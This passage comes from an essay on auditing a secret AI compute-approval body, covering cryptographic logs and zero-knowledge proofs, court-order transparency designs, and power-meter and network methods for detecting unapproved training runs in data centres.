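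The rule behind a decision can also be secret. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a cryptographic way to hold officials to account for laws that the public can't read. An approving body could similarly commit to a secret list of dangerous techniques, then prove that a refused method was on the list before the application arrived.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a program's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its users accountable. They made a related proposal for automated decisions, in which an agency commits to its decision rule in advance and then proves that it applied the same rule to everyone. That would expose an official who changed the rule for a friend, but it would not show that the rule was fair.

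### A system for secret surveillance orders

Frankle and colleagues designed a full system for American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders, which hides them from the public and from the person under investigation. Seals should expire, but courts forget many of them. Federal judge Stephen Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, listing facts such as the type of data and the length of the seal. The researchers wanted their system to offer more assurance than these cover sheets while revealing less information.

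In their design, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public log, along with the date the seal ends. The police agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If naming the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of the last thousand orders without showing which.

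A data centre operator could use that last kind of proof to show that the job on its chips matched one of the body's recent approvals. A rival reading the log wouldn't learn whose job it was.

The courts would also use a method called secure multiparty computation to calculate totals without pooling their files. Suppose a defence ministry has 2,000 chips on exempt work. It splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 9,140, −12,310 and 5,170, and sends each part to a different server, so no server receives the original number. Every other ministry does the same. Each server adds up the parts it received, and the three sums together give the total for all the ministries.

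The researchers measured how well the components ran.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments have the same content | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | About a third of a second |
| Storage for the keys needed to create proofs | About 1 gigabyte |
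| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds, once the servers have the data |
| Counting how many judges exceed a limit | Tens of minutes for large groups |

These tests ran on a single computer, with random data for the totals, and not in a working court. But the United States has only about 900 federal judges, and an approving body would probably make no more than a few thousand decisions a year, so the computing required is not a serious obstacle to logging decisions this way.

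Setting up the system needs more care, because anyone who knows the random numbers used to create the proof keys can forge proofs. Several institutions can create the keys together, and the keys are safe if at least one institution is honest and destroys its share of the random numbers. Other countries should join the United States and China in doing this, so that outsiders don't have to trust that the two aren't colluding.

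### What a perfect log would still miss

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make people log what really happened. An inspector who could read 95% of an applicant's data might enter 70%, and every later proof would be valid but based on a false number. Applicants who see their own entries can catch some of these errors, but this check fails when the false entry favors them.

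Secret decisions are harder to check when they depend on judgment. A computer can test whether a job is below 10^24 FLOP, but if inspectors have to judge whether the job could help someone design a pathogen, a proof can only establish that two of them signed the decision. A biased inspector who follows the procedure will therefore produce a log with no errors.

The court system also depends on judges following the protocol, and uses their commitments to keep police and companies honest. Workload approval can't rely on the same assumption, because the officials who make the decisions are the people outsiders most want to check.

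Finally, entries may be missing. If a police agency and a company collude, they can post nothing. The design also doesn't require agencies to log requests they never turned into demands for data. An approving body should log each application when it arrives, or withdrawn and pending ones could go unrecorded. Applicants should get a receipt with the entry number, so they can complain if the entry never appears in the log.

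### Comparing the log with the chips

A job run without permission leaves no application or receipt, but it still uses chips. A facility with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 × 24 × 30). If the jobs in its log add up to 6.5 million chip-hours, the operator has to account for the other 0.7 million.

Some of that will be innocent, since chips break, wait for data and stand idle between jobs. But the gap is large compared with the runs that need permission. The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, which H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform in about 0.7 million chip-hours. The gap is large enough to fit Application A twice or Application B 25 times. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the smallest that needs approval, takes about 7,000 chip-hours. To rule out one such run by accounting alone, inspectors would have to explain 99.9% of the facility's time.

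Electricity meters can help show whether the chips not accounted for in the log are idle or secretly training. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. The logged jobs would use 4,550 megawatt-hours. The remaining chips would add 70 if they were idle and 490 if they were training, a difference of 420. But a 10% uncertainty in how much electricity the logged jobs needed would be about 455 megawatt-hours, enough to hide all the secret training. A monthly electricity bill therefore won't show whether the remaining chips were training, and inspectors need to look at how power use varies from moment to moment.

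The operator could also make the accounts balance by falsely logging the missing 0.7 million hours as customer service when it had used them to train a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) similarly says that meters can't by themselves confirm that the declared work ran. To catch a false entry, inspectors would need reruns of sampled jobs, which the MIRI draft allows.

Inspectors who reconcile the log with chip use also cannot detect a missing denial, because a refused job uses no chips. This matters for detecting favoritism, and only the applicant's receipt can reveal the omission. Reconciliation also covers only the facilities that inspectors know about.

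### How mature is this in 2026?

Researchers have begun to test meters on real chips. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to AI hardware. He trained software to recognise idling and inference, and to flag anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9% of short windows of forbidden training, even when he used five tricks to disguise it. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between inference jobs, typically within three seconds.

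The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that pace a single monitor would raise about 80 a month, and a facility might need hundreds of monitors. Kimpson also found that an operator who secretly trained a model during the initial recording could cause the software to classify training as normal. The monitor could then miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. An approving body also permits some training, and a meter that only detects training can't distinguish an approved run from an unapproved one.

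One power meter for a whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for the regular rhythm that training produces in a facility's power use. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs. Of eight ways to hide it, only wildly varying the amount of work in each step worked well. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, it also nearly doubled the computing needed, or increased it even more. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data.

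Inspectors need records from inside the facility to learn what a job did, not merely that it was training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how two rival governments might get them. Simple devices on the network cables would fingerprint all traffic and send only the fingerprints to the foreign inspectors, who would later pick some fingerprints at random. The operator would put the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises, where at least three computers, trusted by different parties, would rerun the work and release a verdict only if their results matched. Nuclear inspectors have prototypes of a similar arrangement, in which a device measures a warhead and shows them only a pass or fail.

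Checking a random sample keeps the workload manageable. If 1% of entries are false, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But much of the hardware does not exist yet, and the draft leaves open how to install it securely and what to do when a mismatch might be cheating or a fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one of the network devices. The device would make the results of a secret job harder to smuggle out, but would not directly prevent the job.

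A national body could use a simpler method, confidential computing, in which a chip certifies which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this method to public grants and describes it as becoming practical for language models. American and Chinese inspectors would have more trouble using it, because they would need to agree on whose chip to trust.

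Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the sealed room, but proving facts about an AI computation takes far more computing than proving facts about a form. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a demonstration in which an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The chip could do the processing itself in under half a second at 40% of its rated speed. At that ratio, proving all of A's training would take nearly two thousand times as much computing as the training, so for now such proofs are useful only for small samples.

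As far as the public record shows, nobody has run a complete system of this kind in a working data centre. A body set up now could use methods from 2018 to log its decisions and prove facts about them, but it would have to rely on people to check what the chips had done.

### Putting the auditor and the log together

An auditor can judge whether a decision was fair, and a log can stop the body from rewriting the file before the auditor arrives. Each quarter, the body would close its log and publish the latest fingerprint. A public lottery draw would then select the entries for the auditor to read, so neither side could influence the choice. The auditor would check that each file matched its commitment, compare it with the applicant's papers, and look for similar cases with different outcomes.

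The auditor could also commit to the full text of its report before the body asks for any cuts. If the body then removed a damaging passage, claiming that it revealed a hazard, the auditor could publish the original once the danger had passed, and everyone could check whether the claim was true.

For X and Y, the auditor should read all four files instead of choosing some by lottery, since there are so few. If the auditor then announced "We found unequal treatment among the largest runs," X could infer that the body had probably refused Y. To avoid this, the auditor could publish one verdict covering runs of every size and send the details to Y privately. Y could then use its own random string to prove the refusal to a court or a newspaper, if it decided that exposing the favoritism was worth letting X know.
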